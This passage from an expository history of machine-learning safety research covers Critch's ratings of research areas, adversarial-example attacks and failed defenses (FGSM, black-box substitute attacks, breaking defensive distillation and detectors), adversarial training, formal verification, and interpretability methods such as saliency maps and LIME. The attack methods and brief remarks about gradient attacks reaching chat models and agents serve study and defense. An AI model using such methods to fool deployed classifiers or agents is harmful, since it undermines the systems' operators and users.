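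Critch gave robustness a low score because he expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough, so better research would mainly bring the release date forward. Christiano objected in the comments that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If they release a system when the sum of its qualities reaches some threshold, research that raises reliability makes the released system more reliable and somewhat slower. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions. Christiano also thought the score overlooked the field's purpose, which is to find out whether a system will still have a property after release when people can check for it only during training. A system whose goals seem fine until conditions change is an example of this problem.

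Critch rated fairness research highly for reasons that have little to do with preventing errors. In Critch's view, it makes computer scientists think about values that serve a whole society, and it draws attention to the unfairness of exposing everyone to a risk that only a few people chose. It also shows that some public demands on AI companies are technically possible to meet, so companies can less easily dismiss them. Critch acknowledged that most fairness work "has not been done with existential safety in mind."

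Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective", and they concern the value of new work in 2020. But Critch also estimated how neglected each area had been in 2015, giving interpretability 8 out of 10, fairness 7 and robustness to unfamiliar data 5. If those estimates are roughly right, commercial demand had not yet drawn many researchers into the first two areas, and an early paper on either probably added more than a similar paper would have five years later.

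### Where the two sides disagree

Researchers disagree about whether a researcher's aim matters in deciding what counts as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by aim, while Critch's rating of fairness disregards it. Ren and colleagues distrust labels based on who did the work. They complain that papers from safety teams and famous safety researchers count as safety research by default, even when they would pass as ordinary capabilities work with a different framing and author list. This is a choice about what the lag should measure, so more experiments won't settle it.

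Another question is whether the failures this research studied are the same kind that concern the AI risk community. They plausibly are if advanced systems take their goals from learned networks that fail under pressure, or if they stop pursuing a goal in unfamiliar conditions, but they are not if the main danger is a system that does exactly what its designers rewarded.

The two sides also disagree about whether the early methods carried over to more capable models. Evidence is most useful on this question, because researchers have had about a decade to try those methods on newer systems. The answer may differ for attacks, defenses, interpretability methods and definitions of fairness.

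## Adversarial examples

Spammers were fooling machine-learning systems about ten years before researchers fooled a deep network. Security researchers studied the spammers' tricks, and after 2013 deep learning researchers took up the same problem, mostly without knowing the older work. The two groups produced attacks, defenses and a few mathematical proofs. Researchers still use the same image benchmarks as in 2017, so we can see how well each has lasted.

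### Spam filters and malware detectors

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its early researchers, dates the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how to get past spam filters, and rejects the common belief that it began in 2014 with deep networks. A typical filter in 2004 was linear, meaning it gave each word a weight and added up the weights. Suppose "prize" counts 3 points, "meeting" counts −2, and the filter blocks any message that scores 2 or more. A message containing "prize" gets blocked, but if the sender adds "meeting", the score falls to 1 and the message goes through. Senders could also misspell the words with the highest weights and keep the message readable.

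Before 2010, researchers were already trying to defend spam filters by training them with more even weights, so that a spammer had to change more words. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached pictures, and when filters learned to read text from pictures, spammers covered the pictures with random noise. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues proposed a general scheme that distinguished attacks on a system's training data from attacks on the finished system, and Ling Huang and colleagues developed it further in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011).

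Many in the field hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built one to detect malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack on it worked for only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the classifier's calculation was too complicated for an attacker to reverse. Biggio, Roli and their collaborators saw that an attacker could use the gradient of the classifier's score instead, since it shows which features to change and in which direction. Later in 2013 they used gradients to fool nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. They also showed that an attacker without access to a classifier could train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and expect the result to fool the original. Šrndić and Laskov then used the method to evade PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust.

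This work matters for dating the start of safety research. If research is classified by its aims, Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper is hard to count as safety research because it mentions no harm. A paper published the same year by Biggio's group easily qualifies, since the group set out to find weaknesses in security software before criminals did. It is less clear that this was research on *deep* learning, because the group studied handwritten digits and security tasks such as malware detection, not the large image networks of 2012.

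### The smallest change that alters a label

Szegedy and colleagues came across adversarial examples while studying what deep networks had learned. (Their paper also reported that single units in a network are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.) They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network label it differently. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals, although according to Biggio and Roli, the researchers had expected the changes to affect the background or the shape of the object.

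Their method treats the search as an optimization problem. Let x be an image whose m pixel values lie between 0 and 1, f the classifier, l the wrong label that the attacker wants, and r the change to the image. The problem is to

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A label either changes or it doesn't, so it gives a gradient method nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem,

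minimize c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

in which the loss falls smoothly as the network comes to favor the label l. The constant c is the price of changing the image. If it is too high, the picture hardly changes and keeps its label; if it is too low, the picture changes more than necessary. They tried different values to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. The gradients come from the backward pass described earlier, continued down to the pixels.

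For AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel value, or less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The network labeled the published examples, which included ordinary objects and animals, as ostriches. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, since the classifier still got 51% of the digits right under random noise about sixteen times as large, which made them hard for a person to read.

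Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, a property now known as transfer. They split 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples made for the first network caused errors in the second 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Transfer was much stronger between networks trained on the same data. A network of a different design trained on the same half as the first got 98% of the enlarged examples wrong.

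Szegedy and colleagues then calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product for all eight layers is nearly 800,000. A large limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. The researchers suggested penalizing large limits during training because a small one would rule such examples out.

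### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that models are vulnerable because they respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. This explanation applies to spam filters as well as to deep networks.

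Take a linear classifier with the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most ε. If η is the vector of changes, the score becomes w·x + w·η. To raise it as much as possible, the attacker increases every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and decreases every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w). Each pixel then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so if the average size of a weight is m, the total effect is

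w·η = ε·m·n.

With four pixels, weights of 2, −1, 1 and −2, and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is 0.1 × 1.5 × 4, where 1.5 is the average size of the weights. For a scanned digit with 784 pixels and weights of the same average size, the score rises by 0.1 × 1.5 × 784 = 117.6, although no pixel changes by more than before. If the attacker instead moved each pixel up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel. Assuming weights of equal size, the typical change would be 0.1 × 1.5 × √784 = 4.2.

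The growth with n assumes that the average weight stays the same size as pixels are added, which isn't guaranteed. The advantage over random noise, a factor of √n (28 in this example), doesn't depend on that assumption. This advantage explains why the digits were still classified correctly under heavy noise but misclassified after a slight change in the right direction.

A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough. The function max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces, and designers prefer such functions because networks made of them are easy to train. If that is the cause, an attacker should be able to treat the network's error J as a straight line near the image and skip the long search. This gives the *fast gradient sign method*,

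x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels. It takes one backward pass.

With ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves digits readable, the shortcut caused a deep network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color photographs in ten categories, a change of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%.

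Attacks that needed little computation also made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with equal weight on its error for each original image and its error for an altered version, and they generated new alterations as the network changed. The error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary test digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% for a larger network. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same size added, and the error rate on adversarial examples stayed between 86% and 90%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81%. More seriously, they measured the 17.9% with the same one-step attack they had used in training, and later work showed that a network can learn to resist that attack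 and little else.

### Attacks through a camera and over the internet

All of these attackers could read the network's weights and feed it exact pixel values. Two papers in 2016 removed one advantage each.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images and their originals on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor light, and gave the cropped pictures to a standard ImageNet classifier. They used 102 random images for each combination of method and size of change. When the fast method changed pixel values by up to 16 out of 255, the classifier was right on 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images and 79.8% of the photographed originals. Its accuracy on the digital versions of the adversarial images was 36.3%, so printing and photographing them hardly weakened the attack.

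A more refined attack survived printing and photographing less well. It took many small steps toward the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, and it cut accuracy on digital images to 1%. Accuracy on photographs of the printed images was 60%, because the attack relied on fine details that the camera lost. Kurakin and colleagues did not try to allow for the camera, and they expected attacks that did so to succeed more often. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports this. It repeats the experiment on six images with an attack that uses the classifier's outputs for the photographs, and in many cases accuracy fell to zero.

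The other paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), assumed an attacker who cannot see inside the model and can only submit inputs to an online service and read the labels it returns. The attacker starts with a few images, such as ten of each digit, and submits them for labeling. The attacker trains a substitute network on the results, then uses the substitute's gradients to make new images in the directions where its output changes fastest, and submits those too. Each round doubles the collection. After several rounds, the substitute's boundaries between labels roughly match the target's, and adversarial examples made for the substitute tend to fool the target too. Querying the service with random noise didn't work, because noise is too unlike real inputs.

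A deep network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89%. Papernot and colleagues had created these models through their own accounts, rather than attacking a product in use, but they had no access to the models' internals. Keeping a model's internals secret was therefore weak protection, at least for simple image tasks.

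### Defenses that failed

Researchers proposed many defenses in these years, but most failed under determined testing. The best known was defensive distillation, which a team led by Papernot introduced. In this method, an engineer trains a network, records the probabilities it gives to every label for each training image, and trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities. The team hoped the second network would have fewer blind spots. In early tests, the method reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

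Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley explained the result in a short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). A network's last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into probabilities. If the scores of two labels differ by 2, softmax gives about 88% and 12%, and a small change to the image shifts both. If they differ by 200, the smaller probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷ and the gradient is almost zero. Distillation made the raw scores much larger, so attacks that followed the gradient failed even though adversarial examples still existed. By scaling the scores back down and making two other small changes, Carlini and Wagner fooled the defended network on 96.4% of digits while changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

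Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed with three stronger attacks, one for each common way of measuring a change: the number of pixels altered (L₀), the ordinary straight-line distance (L₂) and the largest change to any pixel (L∞). All three work with the raw scores Z and so avoid the problem with softmax. The L₂ version minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c·max(max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z_t, −κ),

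where t is the label that the attacker wants. The second term keeps pushing until the score of t leads every other by a margin κ, and then stops. The attacks succeeded on every image they tried, whether or not the network had been through distillation.

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods and defeated all of them. When the attack took the detector into account, five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One of the ten methods added an extra label for "adversarial" to a digit classifier, and it caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made without knowledge of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the modified network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only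 about 10% larger than those needed to fool the original network.

The detectors had learned to recognize the output of particular attacks, which is much easier than recognizing adversarial examples in general. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (July 2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues counted 18 defenses that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than reported. They also noted that in some papers a defense scored better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. Since the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, such a result means the test was faulty.

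### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a precise statement of what a defense should achieve. Let S be the set of changes that the attacker may make, for example any change of at most ε per pixel. Training should then solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

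where L is the network's error on an image x with the correct label y, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attacker's task, finding the permitted change δ that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the defender's, choosing weights that keep the damage low. If the error stays low for every δ in S, no permitted attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

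In practice no one can calculate the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step at a smaller size and, after each step, moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to its edge. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. They then trained the network as usual on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, implies that this lowers the worst-case error if the attack finds the true maximum and the functions are smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the error fell steadily in the experiments.

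Adversarial training can fail if the attack used in training misses the worst permitted change to an image, because the network then learns to resist the wrong changes. Mądry and colleagues ran their many-step attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final errors were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Training on one-step examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, gave no resistance to the many-step attack when the permitted change was large. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against the many-step attack assigned every image the same label.

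The table shows how often the trained networks were right.

| Test | Handwritten digits, change up to 0.3 of the scale | CIFAR-10, change up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, strongest version tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

An ordinary network had classified only 6.4% of the digits correctly under the fast method alone, so the improvement was large. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network misclassified more than half of the attacked images, and its accuracy on unaltered images was about eight points below the 95.2% that the same design reached with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to break the networks, a sensible precaution because earlier defenses had been broken.

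### Proofs about small networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that takes a network and a property, such as "no input in this range produces that output", and either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed attack, which shows only that one method found no counterexample.

The difficulty comes from the function max(0, z). Each unit is either on, passing z along unchanged, or off, giving zero. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network becomes linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can settle the question quickly. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids going through them all. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, allows them to violate the max(0, z) relationship temporarily,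 and corrects the violations as it goes. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only if the corrections keep failing, and many units never need this. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Katz and colleagues applied the program to 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system on unmanned aircraft, each with 300 units. They proved, for example, that the advice would always be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and never if it was close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to some inputs could not alter the advice.

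This comes closer than anything else in the early work to the guarantees that MIRI's 2016 agenda called for, and its purpose was clearly to prevent accidents. However, the networks were tiny next to AlexNet, although they were ten times as large as any that earlier tools had handled. The method also works only for properties that can be written as limits on numbers. Distance and course are easy to express that way, but nobody knows how to write "this picture shows a dog" as a set of inequalities over pixels. Researchers have kept working on the limit on network size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest that still compares tools by their speed and the size of network they can handle.

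### Whether anyone would attack this way

By 2018 the literature on defenses was large, and most of it assumed an attacker who is given a random image, can change each pixel only slightly, and succeeds if the model misclassifies the result. Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, argued that this was a toy game. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing example.

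Real attackers have more freedom. A spammer writes a message from scratch and has no original to stay close to. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. The favorite example in papers on defenses was a stop sign with subtle markings that a driverless car would misread. Papernot and colleagues had opened their paper with it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that it is far easier to knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs could leave passengers worse off.

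They also objected to measuring the change pixel by pixel. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but counts as a large change, while other changes of the same measured size are obvious.

Supporters of the research can answer that a model that fails against small changes will also fail against real attackers, who can make any change, including a small one. Mądry and colleagues had described robustness to a well-defined class of attacks as a stepping stone, and a precise rule at least let Carlini and Wagner show that defenses had failed. As a compromise, Biggio and Roli had already suggested plotting a model's accuracy as the permitted change grows, instead of relying on a single small limit. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there were good reasons unrelated to security for studying small changes, but they objected to papers that claimed a security purpose without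 describing a plausible threat.

That complaint also raises a problem for counting papers by their stated aims. More than fifty papers on defenses followed the standard rules, and many of them gave security as their motive. Counting by stated aims would include all of these, even those that assumed an attacker unlike any in the real world.

Adversarial examples also bear on the AI risk community's concerns. Gilmer and colleagues describe them as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once someone optimizes for it. The agent described earlier, which exploits errors in a learned scoring network, has no reason to stay close to normal inputs. The early research may be relevant to that danger, but resistance to small changes is only part of what such a network would need.

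### What has lasted

Testing is now much stricter. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the usual practice, which grew out of a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others: researchers run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved forms of projected gradient descent. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when AutoAttack's designers applied it to more than 50 defended models, many proved less robust than reported, often by over ten percentage points.

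*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Adversarial training is the main early defense to have held up. The table gives the most robust model on each benchmark, next to the best accuracy any ordinary model has reached on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories.

| Benchmark | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
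|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images has risen by almost 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, and the real gain is probably larger, because AutoAttack is a harder test than theirs. The best model still gets one attacked image in four wrong, after years of work on a problem with ten categories and tiny pictures. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. Improvements in ordinary accuracy did not solve the problem, although some in the AI risk community had assumed they would.

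Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14 points, but a gap remains on every benchmark.

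A perfect robustness score on CIFAR-10 may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how robustness grows with model size and the amount of data, and predicted that it will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also seemed to level off near 90% on adversarially altered images, because some of the images no longer showed the original object. The benchmark's rules therefore explain part of the 25-point gap between the models and a perfect score, but more than half of the gap is still due to model errors.

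Models do worse when attackers can choose their method. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Against the worst of these attacks, each model did worse than random guessing. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of change the model trained on, as one would expect from Gilmer and colleagues' criticism.

There is better evidence that the early attacks carried over to language models than that the defenses did. For example, Ren and colleagues describe a gradient attack that moved from images to chat models. *Auto-ART* also cites work on agents that handle both images and text, in which altered inputs caused systematic failures in locating things in a picture and using software tools.

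Progress on defenses is harder to measure for these systems than for image classifiers. A figure such as 75.3% depends on a fixed set of permitted changes, which the min-max method also needs for training, and text has no natural equivalent of that set. A person who wants a chat model to produce something harmful can write any message, whether or not it resembles an innocent one. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of attacker unconstrained, like the thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone. Defenses against small changes were not designed to stop such an attacker.

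## Looking inside neural networks

An attacker uses gradients with respect to the pixels to find changes that fool a network. In the same years, other mainstream researchers used these gradients to find out what a network had learned. Some made pictures of what a single unit responds to, and others mapped which pixels most influenced a particular answer. They wanted to improve accuracy, earn users' trust, or understand their own models. One of them, Chris Olah, later helped found mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI safety research that tries to work out in detail how a network computes its answers.

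### Drawing what a unit responds to

A unit in the first layer is easy to interpret, because researchers can display its weights as a picture of the pattern it detects. Deeper units don't receive pixels directly, so they need another method. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed activation maximization. If h(x) is a unit's activation for the image x, the method looks for

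x* = arg max h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

which is the image of fixed overall size ρ that activates the unit most. It starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of h with respect to each pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises h, and rescales the image to size ρ. It repeats this until the activation stops rising. The network's weights stay the same throughout.

Without the limit on size, there would often be no best image. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum, so doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, and the search would keep brightening the image forever. With the limit set to ρ = 1, the best two-pixel image for a unit with weights 3 and 4 is (0.6, 0.8), a smaller copy of the weights.

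Erhan and colleagues tried the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images. Nine random starting points mostly led to the same picture, which surprised them, since a deep unit could have responded to many unrelated patterns. They hoped such pictures would help researchers understand how and why deep networks work.

For large networks trained on photographs, a search constrained only by a limit on size produces noise, full of fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in real pictures. Most later papers therefore added regularization, a penalty or rule that keeps the image natural. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), a review of this line of work, relates the noise patterns to adversarial examples.

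Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made pictures of whole classes from a network trained on ImageNet. They maximized

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S_c(I) is the network's raw score for class c and the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. They used the raw score because the easiest way to raise a label's *probability* may be to lower the scores of all the other labels. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several more penalties because the earlier images were hard to recognize.

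The pictures became famous in June 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published *Inceptionism* on Google's research blog. Their method required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs, and the search then turned random noise into recognizable bananas and other objects. The pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because someone was holding the dumbbell in every training photograph. The flaw was in the training photographs, as in the story of the tank network, but this time it was visible in a picture generated from the network.

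Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from ordinary photographs, changing each one to strengthen whatever a chosen layer already responded to. This amounts to maximizing the sum of the layer's squared activations, Σaᵢ². The gradient of a² is 2a, so stronger activations have more influence on each change. If part of a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each step made it look more like one. The team released the code two weeks later under the name *DeepDream*. They suggested using the technique to check what a network had learned and to improve its design, and wondered whether artists might use it too.

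By the time *Feature Visualization* was published, there were three main kinds of regularization. The first penalizes fine detail, which removes noise but also blurs real edges. The second shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The third uses a separate model that has learned what natural images look like. It produces the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which details come from the network under study.

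Searching a dataset for the photographs that most activate a unit would avoid these problems, but such photographs also contain things that merely tend to accompany whatever the unit detects. A generated image is more likely to isolate the cause. Olah and colleagues found it best to use both. For one unit, the generated image looked like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several deliberately varied images, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar color and texture.

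### Tracing an answer back to the pixels

A picture of what a unit responds to doesn't explain why a network gave a particular photograph a particular label. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, worked back from activations to pixels. Their method runs a photograph through the network, picks one activation in a layer and sets the others in that layer to zero. It then reverses the network's operations, one layer at a time:

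1. *Unpool.* The network had kept only the largest value in each small neighborhood. The method remembers where that value was and puts it back there.
2. *Rectify.* It sets negative values to zero, as the network does on the way up.
3. *Filter.* It applies the layer's pattern detectors again, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The reconstruction at the bottom of the network shows the structure that caused the activation. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer detector seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that the detector was responding to grass in the background.

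Zeiler and Fergus wanted better accuracy, and argued that improving a network without understanding it was trial and error. Their pictures of AlexNet's first layer showed detectors for very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer had artifacts because the first moved its detectors across the image four pixels at a time. They reduced the detectors' width from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from 4 pixels to 2. The top-5 error of a single network fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. The new network also had denser connections in three later layers, so the changes prompted by the pictures may not account for all of the gain.

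In "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square over photographs and watched how the network's output changed. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". This test is slow because the network has to run again for every position of the square.

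Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Close to a given image I₀, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient,

w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

The saliency map shows |w| for each pixel, taking the largest of the three values if the image is in color.

A three-pixel "image" is enough to show the calculation. Let the pixels be x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.4 and x₃ = 0.6, and let the network have two hidden units and one score:

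- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) = max(0, 1.2) = 1.2
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₃) = max(0, −0.2) = 0
- S = 3h₁ + 5h₂ = 3.6

The backward pass starts from the score, which changes by 3 for each unit of change in h₁. Since h₁ is on, the gradient for x₁ is 3 × 2 = 6 and the gradient for x₂ is 3 × (−1) = −3. The second hidden unit is off, so nothing passes back through it, and the gradient for x₃ is 0. The saliency map is therefore (6, 3, 0). As a check, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.06 to 3.66, which matches the gradient.

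The zero is misleading because if x₃ dropped to 0, the second hidden unit would turn on and the score would rise to 5.6. A saliency map shows the effect of very small changes, which can differ from the effect of removing an input.

Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in photographs. Their error in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although their network had never been trained on the objects' positions. They credited a similar technique from 2010. They also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's method is almost the same calculation as theirs. The two differ only at the function max(0, z), where the saliency method passes a signal back if the unit was on, while Zeiler and Fergus's method passes it back if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, a popular successor, requires both conditions and gives cleaner pictures.

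### Fairer shares and simpler models

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) addressed the problem of explanations that give zero credit to features that affect a network's output. They wanted to help developers debug networks and help users, such as doctors, see which features a prediction depended on. But when an explanation looks wrong, either the explanation method or the network may be at fault, and they could find no experiment that separated the two. They therefore began with rules that any good method should satisfy. One rule is that if an input differs from a neutral baseline in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get some credit. Another is that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same explanations.

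Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 but is flat beyond x = 1, so the ordinary gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients, the paper's method, averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in input, 2, gives 1, which equals the change in output. When a function has several inputs, the shares attributed to them always add up to the change in output.

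The result depends on the baseline. In the three-pixel network, a black baseline gives shares of 4.8, −1.2 and 0, because the second hidden unit stays off along the whole path. If the baseline instead keeps the first two pixels and blackens only the third, x₃ gets a share of −2. Both sets of shares add up correctly, and the rules don't determine which baseline to choose.

Sundararajan and colleagues noted that economists had used the integrated gradients formula since 1974 to divide the cost of a project among the people who benefit from it. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain rules. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements, each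 with a different set of rules.

User trust was the main concern of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Their method, LIME, doesn't look inside the network at all. To explain one answer, it divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches grayed out, and records the classifier's probability f(z) for each copy z. It then fits a simple model g that adds up one weight for each visible patch, by minimizing

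Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

D measures how far a copy is from the original x, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance, so copies close to the original count most. LIME shows the user only a handful of important patches. It works for any classifier, but its weights describe the classifier's behavior around a single input, and they can be wrong if that behavior is far from linear even close to that input.

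One example in the LIME paper was a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On newly collected websites, it was right only 57.3% of the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues then deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without LIME's explanations and then with them.

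| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

The study was small, and every student saw the photographs twice, so the second look may account for part of the change. It also included no good classifier, so explanations that made people distrust any classifier would have produced the same drop in trust. A separate experiment partly addresses this second problem, because people without machine-learning expertise could usually tell which of two text classifiers would work better on new data.

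LIME also has the aim closest to safety research of these methods. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that acting on unexamined predictions in medicine or terrorism detection could be catastrophic. They meant wrong decisions by ordinary classifiers, not a loss of control over advanced AI.

### Maps that ignored the network

Most researchers judged saliency maps by eye, so a map that outlined the bird in a photograph looked like a good explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a simple edge detector also outlines the bird, although it doesn't use the network at all. They proposed two tests.

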